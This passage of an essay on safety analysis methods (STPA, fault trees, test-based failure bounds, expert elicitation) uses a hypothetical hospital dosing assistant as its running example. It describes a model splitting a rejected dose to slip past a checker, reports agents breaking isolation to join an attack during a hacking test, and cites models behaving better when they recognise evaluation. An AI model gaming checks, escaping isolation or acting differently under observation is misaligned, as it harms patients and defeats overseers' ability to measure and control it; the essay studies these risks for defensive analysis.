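How far this undermines the older methods depends on what counts as a failure. Leveson objects to fault trees with boxes labeled "Software Fails", because software is a design and it isn't clear what it means for a design to fail. A functional FMEA avoids this problem by describing failures as an observer would see them. The 1980 military standard also prompts analysts to ask whether an item could operate too early, and asking this about the leg sensors could have led them to the false signal. But to trace the signal to the engines, they would also have needed to know that the software was already reading the sensors, which other engineers had arranged for an unrelated reason.

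### Causes that run in a circle

According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts can study a system's parts separately and add up the results only if each part operates independently and behaves the same alone as it does in the system. The system must also have no feedback loops, and analysts must be able to examine the interactions two at a time.

A feedback loop could easily develop in the hospital. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's drafts contains an error, and a pharmacist who checks 40 lists a day catches three of the four wrong ones. The manager sees that the pharmacist sends back only 7.5% of the lists, concludes that the pharmacist has time to spare, and raises the workload to 60. The pharmacist now has less time for each list and catches three of the six wrong ones. The share sent back falls to 5%, so the manager concludes that the drafts have improved and considers raising the workload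 again. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but the pharmacist now misses three errors a day instead of one.

Fewer corrections lead to a heavier workload, which leads to fewer corrections, so the loop has no first link. An event tree gives the pharmacist's approval a single probability, which may be accurate only for the month when somebody measured it. The hospital could measure it again every few months, but the tree still wouldn't show that the manager's decisions affect it.

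Leveson argues that safeguards tend to weaken in this way wherever people are under pressure to save time and money. Her main example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Before the leak, the company and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. A worker set off the leak by washing out a pipe without inserting a metal disk. Leveson thinks something else would have caused an accident if the disk had been in place. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar, less harmful leak the year before supports it.

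### Where a chain begins

Analysts also have to decide where a chain starts. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use a route named after the Rozo radio beacon. A pilot then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations that connect the request with the wrong beacon. Among them, the crew did not verify the entry, the approach chart used "R" for Rozo but the computer did not, and the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers. Each explanation is logically sufficient, so an investigator's choice of only one may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

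The hospital's failure chain starts with a routine update by the database supplier. It could just as well start with a purchase contract that doesn't require notice of changes, or with the programmer who made the dose checker rely on the supplier's database.

This objection applies more strongly to accident investigations than to predictions. If the hospital knows how often the supplier changes a unit, that frequency already reflects every reason for the change, including a weak contract, so starting the chain earlier need not alter the estimated number of overdoses. It does affect which remedies the analysts think of, since they are unlikely to suggest renegotiating a contract that isn't in their diagram.

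### The pharmacist's approval under STPA

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step procedure based on this idea.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the hospital, the loss is harm to a patient, and one hazard is "an approved medication list does not match what the patient should receive". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts at this stage, because it makes less obvious causes easier to overlook.
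2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The pharmacist can approve a list or send it back, and sees the draft, the patient's record and the checker's green tick. The manager controls the pharmacist's workload and sees how many lists come back. The diagram therefore includes the loop that the event tree left out. It also shows that the pharmacist never learns what happens to patients after an approval.
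3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts consider four ways in which each action could create a hazard, as in the table below.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe action might have no effect.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the pharmacist's approval |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Pharmacist does not approve a correct list when the patient's evening dose is due |
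| Provided | Pharmacist approves 900 mg a day when 300 mg is right |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Pharmacist approves the list before the kidney test results arrive |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Approval remains in force after the patient's kidneys get worse |

The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time. If the hospital treats an approval as a single click, its analysts can instead list withdrawing the approval as a separate action that might come too late.

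Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but that claim is only about the categories. Analysts still have to think of the dangerous situations within each one.

The fourth step examines the controller's "process model", its picture of the situation. This picture can be wrong because the controller receives false information, misreads or ignores correct information, receives information too late, or works in a system that never supplies it. In the overdose case, the pharmacist takes the green tick to mean that the dose has passed an independent check, but the checker relied on the same altered database and the screen doesn't show this. The analysts could therefore require the screen to show the daily total and the source of the maximum. They would also consider cases where the pharmacist sends a list back after a nurse has printed it.

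### What STPA needs from a closed model

The language model can also be a controller in the diagram. It can request a drug lookup or return a line of the draft. The hospital's program handles both actions, so the analysts can list them and apply the four kinds to each without seeing inside the model. They might write that the model does not request a lookup when the drug's record has changed.

The fourth step is harder because nobody at the hospital can read how the model represents the situation. In conventional software, programmers can often find this information in a variable, such as one that records whether a spacecraft has landed. The hospital can also ask a pharmacist how they interpreted the green tick. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its internal representation.

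Most ways the picture can go wrong still leave evidence outside the model. The hospital can compare a database record with a separate reference to see whether the record was false, check its logs to see whether the record arrived in time, and read its own program to see whether the model ever receives a particular fact. It needs to look inside the model only when the model receives correct information and still gives a wrong answer.

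Suppose a correct record says "300 mg per day", but the model drafts 300 mg three times a day. It may have misread "per day" as "per dose", or read the unit correctly and failed to divide by three. STPA treats the first as a flawed picture of the situation and the second as a flawed method of deciding. The vendor might need to know the cause to retrain the model, but the hospital's limit on the daily total works either way.

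STPA already deals with controllers whose reasoning nobody can inspect, since Leveson and Thomas analyse pilots and software in the same way. But analysts know a good deal about how tired or hurried people make mistakes, and they can interview a pharmacist after an error. They have much less experience with language models, which make some mistakes that no pharmacist would.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three kinds of AI system. The first is a linear regression algorithm, under development in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies. The second is a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses without a person approving them. The lead author discussed it with two researchers every month for eight months. The third is image generators used in storyboarding, which the team studied through eight interviews and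 a workshop with 15 participants. The team found that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI but need adapting to problems such as opacity, which differ from one kind of model to another.

The study is encouraging for the hospital because two of the systems are medical and one leaves the final decision to a clinician. It is a weaker test of closed components, since Rismani and colleagues chose cases partly because they could work closely with the developers. They also asked how to apply STPA and what it offers analysts, not whether it finds more hazards than FMEA.

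### What the comparisons found

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that many evaluations have compared it with fault trees, FMEA, event trees and HAZOP, and that in all of them it found every cause the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost.

Not every comparison agrees. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a vehicle's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that they deliver similar results. The STPA results came from an earlier study, so anyone who worked on both analyses would have known STPA's hazards before starting the FMEA, which could have made the results more alike. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA, but over functional hazard analysis rather than FMEA. It compares the methods' procedures and the safety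 requirements they produce.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. About 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed with standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had emerged in service and that neither group had known about. The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would be more reliable than current practice at catching the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes.

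Withholding the known problems was a good way to test the method. But the report's findings come from the participants' own surveys and evaluations, its lead author co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the 737 MAX's problems were famous by then. A second team also usually finds something the first one missed, as the antibiotic research showed with two teams that both used FMEA, and that alone could explain the new flaws. A fairer trial would have another new team repeat the standard analysis, then compare its discoveries with the STPA team's.

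Google's experience suggests that the method can produce useful results quickly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a 2021 pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, that is about five months of one person's work, or just over a month per incident. However, the estimate of prevented incidents benefits from hindsight, because the incidents had already happened.

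*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, gives a better idea of what the method finds. It describes a 2021 outage involving a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and cut the service's quota as designed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but never notified anyone that it was pending. Engineers had focused much more on how the program adjusted quotas than on the information it received.

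Falzone says Google has since found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis takes weeks of engineers' work. He doesn't say how many of those scenarios an FMEA would also have found. Beginners may need even more effort. Google's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that participants in a two-day workshop struggled to draw useful control structures. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend an expert facilitator, but few hospitals employ one, and the role typically takes years of experience.

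### What fault trees can still do

An engineer who prefers fault trees can point out that the Mars Polar Lander fits into one without difficulty. Let S be the false signal from the legs, R the fact that the software is already reading the sensors, and N the lack of an instruction to ignore the signal. With multiplication for AND, as before:

Engines stop too early = S × R × N

The algebra works as usual even though none of these is a broken part. Zeller's trees for AI components similarly combine a model's weakness with the condition that triggers it. Even the pharmacist's growing workload could fit, if the analysts drew a new tree each month and raised the probability of a mistaken approval each time.

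Leveson and Thomas accept part of this reply, since they describe the chain of events as a subset of their own model. The remaining disagreement is about how analysts find interactions. A fault tree can represent the early start of the lander's software once somebody knows about it. STPA requires analysts to ask what information each controller has and how that information could be wrong, which gives them a better chance of discovering such a problem, though the comparisons so far don't establish how much better.

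STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists. The hospital could end up with 60 scenarios that it can rank by severity but not by likelihood. Two scenarios that could kill a patient would rank equally, even if one happened every month and the other once a century. The hospital therefore can't use STPA to check whether its assistant causes fewer overdoses than the hospital's limit.

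Leveson and Thomas reply that a failure has a meaningful probability only if it follows a statistical pattern, and that failures of software and people do not. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A precise figure can therefore be misleading, but a hospital with a limited budget still has to decide which scenario to deal with first. It could use STPA to find scenarios, and event trees to estimate how likely they are where it has data, such as how often pharmacists approve a wrong dose with a tick beside it.

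### Agents that create their own paths

Fault trees and STPA both start from a diagram of the system. This is a serious limitation with AI agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it and take a series of actions that the diagram doesn't include.

This could happen in the hospital after a small change. Suppose its programmers try to save pharmacists' time by sending rejected drafts back to the model, with the reason, until one passes. The model drafts 600 mg a day for a patient who needs 300. The program rejects the line because it exceeds the daily maximum of 400 mg. The model then writes two lines for the same drug, 300 mg in the morning and 300 mg in the evening. Each is below the maximum, so both pass, and the pharmacist sees two green ticks. This need not involve any intent to deceive, since splitting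 the dose is one way to respond to the rejection.

The retries also invalidate the old probabilities. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of overdoses, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The true figure could be much higher, because each rejection gives the model information about what the next draft has to avoid. The hospital can close this gap by adding up all the lines for each drug, and can avoid the general problem by sending rejected drafts to a pharmacist.

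The objection is harder to answer when many agents have broad abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated independently and reported the following month that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

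A fault tree based on the assumption that the agents were isolated would have left out their cooperation. Anyone who doubted the isolation could easily have added "the agents communicate" as an event. Tracing what came next would have been far harder, because each agent's actions could depend on messages that other agents had not yet written. Even checking only interactions between two agents would have meant considering 719,400 possible pairs.

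STPA has one advantage here because analysts can write down the hazard "agents act on systems outside the test" without predicting how it would happen. They can then require limits on what the agents can reach, and an alarm if any agent exceeds them. But they still use a diagram of the control structure to search for unsafe actions and their causes. A diagram based on the intended design would have had no arrows between the agents, so the analysts would still have had to question for themselves whether the agents were isolated.

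As long as the hospital's own program fixes the order of the steps and the model can only look up drugs and return drafts, the hospital's analysts can trace what happens to a single list from the database to the patient. They can use STPA for the slower changes in how people work. If the hospital later lets the assistant order tests or message doctors, the analysts will no longer be able to draw every path to a bad outcome, so they will need to start with the outcomes they want to prevent.

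## Estimating the probability of one step from outside

The fourth premise of failure analysis is that analysts can assign a probability to each step in a chain, given the steps before it. The obvious way to do this for a closed part is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. If 30 of 200 altered records lead to wrong drafts, the hospital can estimate, without looking inside the model, that the assistant mishandles about 15% of such records, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 21%. Counting is much less informative when a failure is so rare that it never appears in the tests.

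### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose the hospital runs *n* ordinary records through the assistant and finds no dangerous drafts. Let *p* be the true probability that a record leads to one. If the records are independent of one another, the probability that all *n* drafts are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analysts want the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

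*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* tests would happen less than one time in 20. The rate may be far below that limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. For a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the rule gives these limits:

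| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous drafts that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 a year |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 3 a year |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in five years |

To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the hospital therefore needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 474,000 tests.

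At 1,000 records a night, the assistant could produce 300,000 drafts in ten months, but a pharmacist who checks 40 a day would need 7,500 working days to mark them. The hospital would have to use a marking program, and any wrong draft it misses would count as a clean result. If the program catches only 80% of dangerous drafts, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*. The analysts also can't reach the total by running 1,000 records 300 times each. Those repeats would show how much the answers vary but would still cover only 1,000 patients.

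### Two results from 1993

Aviation needs far lower failure rates than the hospital does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US requirement that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers running in parallel about 342 years.

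In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether engineers could avoid this problem. One idea is for separate teams to write versions of a program that then vote. If the versions fail independently, they are very unlikely to fail together. But two teams may misunderstand the same requirement, and an experiment to show that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for single programs or for sets of voting versions.

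Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose an analyst starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this is about one half. So after 300,000 clean tests, the analyst has only an even chance that the next 300,000 records will cause no trouble. To be 99% sure, they would need almost 30 million clean tests. An analyst who already had good reason to trust the program could manage with fewer, but most of their confidence would then come from that reason and not from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence such as good development practice and experience with similar products,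 and doubted that it could make up for the missing tests.

The hospital can accept a less demanding target, so it can run enough tests. The bigger problem is that the rule of three depends on several assumptions that are often false for language models.

### When the tests differ from use

A failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the assistant gets one in 1,000 long records dangerously wrong and makes no such mistakes on short ones. If 1% of the test records are long, the tests will show about one failure in 100,000. If 10% of real patients have long records, the rate on the wards will be one in 10,000. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that a model's outputs in the laboratory are unlikely to establish how it will behave in other environments or with real users. The hospital can get closer to real use by testing with records from past admissions, although those contain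 only drugs and units that have already appeared in the database.

The model version also has to stay fixed. If the vendor updates the model every 60 nights, the hospital can run only 60,000 records on each version, and the bound never falls below 1 in 20,000. The analysts could combine results from several versions, but they would have to assume that no update made the model worse.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Engineers can assume this of a valve, but not of a pharmacist, who may check more carefully when observed. Some language models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

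In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. After the training, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 0.4% of cases, down from 13%, and the smaller o4-mini in 0.3%, down from 8.7%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Newer models have since replaced o3 and o4-mini, but testers can't assume that the newer ones are worse at recognising a test.

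The effect on a failure estimate can be large. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, then:

Failure rate in tests = (1 − *a*) × failure rate in use

If *a* is 90%, the tests show a tenth of the true rate, and 300,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour on the wards. An outside tester usually doesn't know *a*. The model's written reasoning may give some indication, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

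The model could easily recognise the hospital's invented patients if they were all born on 1 January. A better test is to run the assistant on real admissions for six months without showing anyone its drafts, then compare the drafts with the lists that pharmacists wrote. This uses the right mix of patients and gives the model few clues that it is being tested. But it produces only about 10,000 records, so even if the assistant made no errors, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 3 in 10,000.

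### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

The rule of three counts each result as either a failure or a success. If the assistant happens to write a safe draft for each of two records, the rule treats them the same, even if the assistant would fail once in 100 runs on one and never on the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences in failure probability. They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of inputs increases.

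The method extrapolates beyond the sample by assuming that −log *p* for the worst input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the hospital runs each of 1,000 records many times. The tenth-worst record, which represents the top 1 in 100, leads to a dangerous draft in 0.1% of runs, and the worst, which represents the top 1 in 1,000, does so in 1%.

| Records | Failure probability of the worst one | Logarithm (base 10) |
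|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) | −2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | −1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | −0.89 |

Each logarithm is two thirds of the one above it. Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest values instead of just two, but extrapolate the same way. The hospital would learn that one of its next 100,000 patients probably has a record that would make the assistant fail about one time in eight.

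The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the extremes, was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 on the same scale). Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

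The direction of the errors matters as much as their size, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An error of a factor of 50 is large by most standards, but the estimate may still be good enough to separate a failure that will probably occur within a month from one that the hospital may never see.

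For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which they could read from a single run. Customers with black-box access often can't see these probabilities, so they have to repeat each query instead, and measuring a failure rate of 0.1% takes thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 answers per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Analysts can save effort by stopping early on records that look safe, since the forecast depends only on the worst ones.

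Most of Jones and colleagues work at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many inputs as they had sampled, and they gave no error ranges. They drew the small sample and the large one from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the inputs change. The hospital could therefore use the method to estimate how often the assistant will fail on its usual kinds of records, but not how often it will fail after the supplier changes a unit, unless the sample already included records with that change.

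### A simulated attack

A high failure rate in a test can also be hard to translate into a failure rate in real use. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a new AI agent tasks in a simulated network, with the developer's filters for hacking switched off. In 30% of runs, the agent completes a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody asked for, against targets outside its assignment. An older agent does the same in 6% of runs.

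The comparison would suggest that the newer agent is much more likely to take this step in that setting. But the 30% is a probability conditional on that setting. To work out how often such attacks would happen in use, an analyst would also need to know how many real tasks offer a similar opportunity, how often the filters would fail to stop the agent, and whether it would behave differently on a real network. The simulation measures none of these, so its result would not be a forecast that the agent will attack someone in three tasks out of ten.

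### Asking experts

Some steps can't be tested. The hospital can't make the supplier change a unit 300 times to see how often the supplier warns its customers. In such cases, analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

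Murray and colleagues combine elicitation with test results in six steps in their methodology paper. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the steps work as follows.

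1. **Choose a scenario.** The analysts specify the type of attacker, target and method.
2. **Break it into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Success itself has several steps, such as getting into the network and copying data.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** Using industry reports and expert advice, they assume ten criminal groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per attack. This comes to roughly $102 million a year.
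4. **Choose indicators.** These are measurements of what an AI model can do, such as its results on a set of hacking exercises.
5. **Ask how AI changes each quantity.** Experts estimate, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get in with help from a model that can solve a given exercise.
6. **Combine the answers.** A computer repeatedly picks values at random from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time, which produces a range of totals.

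For the fifth step, the cyber team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of answers. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took so long that the team used human experts for only one of its nine models.

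The experts differed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. That may be partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had been shown, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do.

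The indicators are sometimes only weakly related to the questions. Neither of the two benchmarks tests negotiation, so the experts had to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations from a model's results on exercises that include cryptography. The cyber team acknowledges this and advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Language models as experts

The team used simulated experts to estimate the values in the other eight models. It wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each one, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences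 made the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated one in some cases.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did. This agreement is not evidence of greater certainty, because the five descriptions all went to the same language model. The simulated experts were also occasionally inconsistent, predicting that an AI model able to solve harder exercises would help attackers less.

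Even with this agreement, their ranges were wide. They put the chance that an attacker using the best AI models of October 2025 would run malicious code on the victim's computer at 10% to 92%, with a most likely value of 61%. Their estimates of total ransomware damage in the scenario ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Both ranges run from the 5th percentile to the 95th. These ranges reflect the uncertainty, but a hospital that learned its pharmacist would miss between 10% and 92% of errors would still have to measure the rate.

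In two of the nine models, giving attackers the best available AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that clumsy AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible, but Murray and colleagues found another reason. The baseline estimates included a small chance of very high damage. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges that left this out, which lowered the average even where they predicted that AI would make little difference. An analyst who looked only at the totals could have mistaken the effect of these narrower ranges for an effect of AI.

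Simulated experts cost little and can answer thousands of questions, but their answers are hard to verify. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants found the simulated experts' agreement with human experts promising, but also point out that the human answers are uncertain and that no record of actual harm exists to check either group against. The method is also circular, since a language model would be estimating the risk from systems like itself. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and showed a positive bias.

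The hospital can at least test how well its own experts estimate. Before asking three pharmacists and two database engineers how often a supplier might change a unit, the analysts could ask them questions with checkable answers, such as how many of 200 altered records will lead to wrong drafts, and then run the records. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only four times out of ten, the analysts should widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight. They could test a language model with the same questions. The test wouldn't prove that the experts or the model are right about the supplier, but it would identify people who are overconfident about the hospital's own systems.

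### What outsiders can estimate, and what the internals might add

The evidence is better for some steps in the hospital's original failure chain than for others. The table assumes that the supplier has sent 36 monthly updates without changing a unit.

| Step, given the ones before it | Evidence from outside | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier changes the unit | 36 updates without a change | At most about 8% per update |
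| Model drafts a wrong dose | 30 wrong drafts from 200 altered records | 10% to 21%, for this version and these records |
| Checker passes the draft | The hospital's own code | Certain, because it reads the same altered field |
| Pharmacist approves it | Errors planted in a training exercise | A rough rate, probably too low because staff know it is an exercise |
| Patient is harmed | Clinical studies of the drug | Fairly good for common drugs |

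The least certain figure is the one for the supplier, which doesn't involve AI. A limit of 8% per update allows almost one change a year, and the hospital can't narrow it much without waiting for more updates or asking the supplier. The hospital knows more about the language model, even though the model is far more complicated, because it can run the model as often as it likes.

More access to the model would help. If the vendor disclosed the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, the hospital could measure rare failures without thousands of repeated runs. With access to the weights, analysts could try to find an internal pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and see whether the failure rate changes. That would give them some idea of *a*, the share of tests the model recognises as tests.

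Another method is to search for inputs that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs. Finding a failure this way shows that it is possible, but not how often it will happen.

The most useful discovery would be a failure mechanism whose trigger outsiders can identify in their own records. Suppose researchers found that the model loses track of units when a list contains more than 40 drugs. The hospital could count how many of its patients take that many, perhaps 3 in 1,000, and test the assistant on several hundred such records to see how often it fails. It could do both in a week, whereas a random sample of 1,000 records would include only about three of these patients. Interpretability researchers can't yet provide such explanations reliably, and the vendor would have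 to let them study the model. Until then, the hospital can look for the same kind of pattern in its pharmacists' corrections.

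## Combining the steps into one probability

The fifth premise of failure analysis is that analysts can combine the probabilities of separate steps into one figure for the whole chain. For three events A, B and C, the exact rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A longer chain adds a factor for each step, and each factor is the step's probability given all the steps before it. The rule holds however strongly the steps affect one another. If they don't affect one another at all, they are independent, and the analyst can leave out the conditions:

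P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

The shorter version is convenient because analysts can measure each probability separately, but its answer is too low if one failure makes the next more likely.

Harm can also arrive by more than one route. For two routes, the rule is:

P(route 1 or route 2) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) − P(both)

Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting cases where both happen. Omitting it makes the answer too high, but never more than twice the correct value. Multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent can cause a much larger error.

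### Thirty times more overdoses

Suppose 1 in 500 of the hospital's drafts contains a dangerous dose. In tests with ordinary mistakes, the checker misses 1 in 20 and the pharmacist approves 1 in 10. If the three failures are independent, a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in 100,000 drafts.

Now suppose the wrong drafts come from a bad update to the drug database. The update also raised the maximum dose in half of the affected records, so the checker passes half of the wrong drafts. The pharmacist approves three in ten of those, because the dose agrees with the database and has a green tick beside it.

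| Assumption | Draft is wrong | Checker passes it | Pharmacist approves it | All three | With 20,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | One in five years |
| Shared database fault | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 | 3 in 10 | 3 in 10,000 | Six a year |

The result is thirty times higher, although the model makes no more mistakes than before. Dependence between the two safeguards can't explain all of the increase. If the checker missed only 1 in 20 of these drafts, the total could not exceed 1 in 10,000, even if the pharmacist approved everything the checker passed. The rest of the increase comes from the hospital having measured its safeguards on ordinary mistakes, because those rates don't apply to database faults.

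A mixture of causes is more realistic. If one wrong draft in ten comes from the database and the others are ordinary mistakes, the share of wrong drafts that reach patients is:

(0.9 × 1/20 × 1/10) + (0.1 × 1/2 × 3/10) = 0.0045 + 0.015 = 1.95%

That comes to about 4 overdoses in 100,000 drafts. The hospital would still underestimate the risk if it measured each safeguard on exactly this mixture and then multiplied the averages. The checker would miss 9.5% and the pharmacist 12%, which multiply to 1.14%. Both averages are accurate, but the pharmacist is most likely to miss the same drafts that the checker misses.

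### Common causes that outsiders can't see

A common cause is a single fault that defeats several safeguards assumed to fail independently. The hospital's analysts would look for one by asking what the safeguards share, but they may not be able to tell if the safeguards include a component whose internals they cannot inspect.

The database sends the hospital a dose and a maximum, each with a unit. The supplier might store the two units in separate fields, or store one unit and attach it to both numbers. Both arrangements return identical records as long as the unit is right, so without the schema, the analysts could not tell which one the supplier uses until the unit changed, even after years of normal operation.

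Language models can also share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose the hospital buys a second assistant from another vendor to review the drafts. Vendors can build a product by further training another company's base model, and they don't always disclose which model they used. If both assistants come from the same base model, they may both misread "mg per dose", but the hospital's diagram would show them as separate boxes from two companies.

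### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program, and the versions then vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

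Six versions never failed, and all but four gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. If the failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, so joint failures were about ten times as common as the shorter rule predicts.

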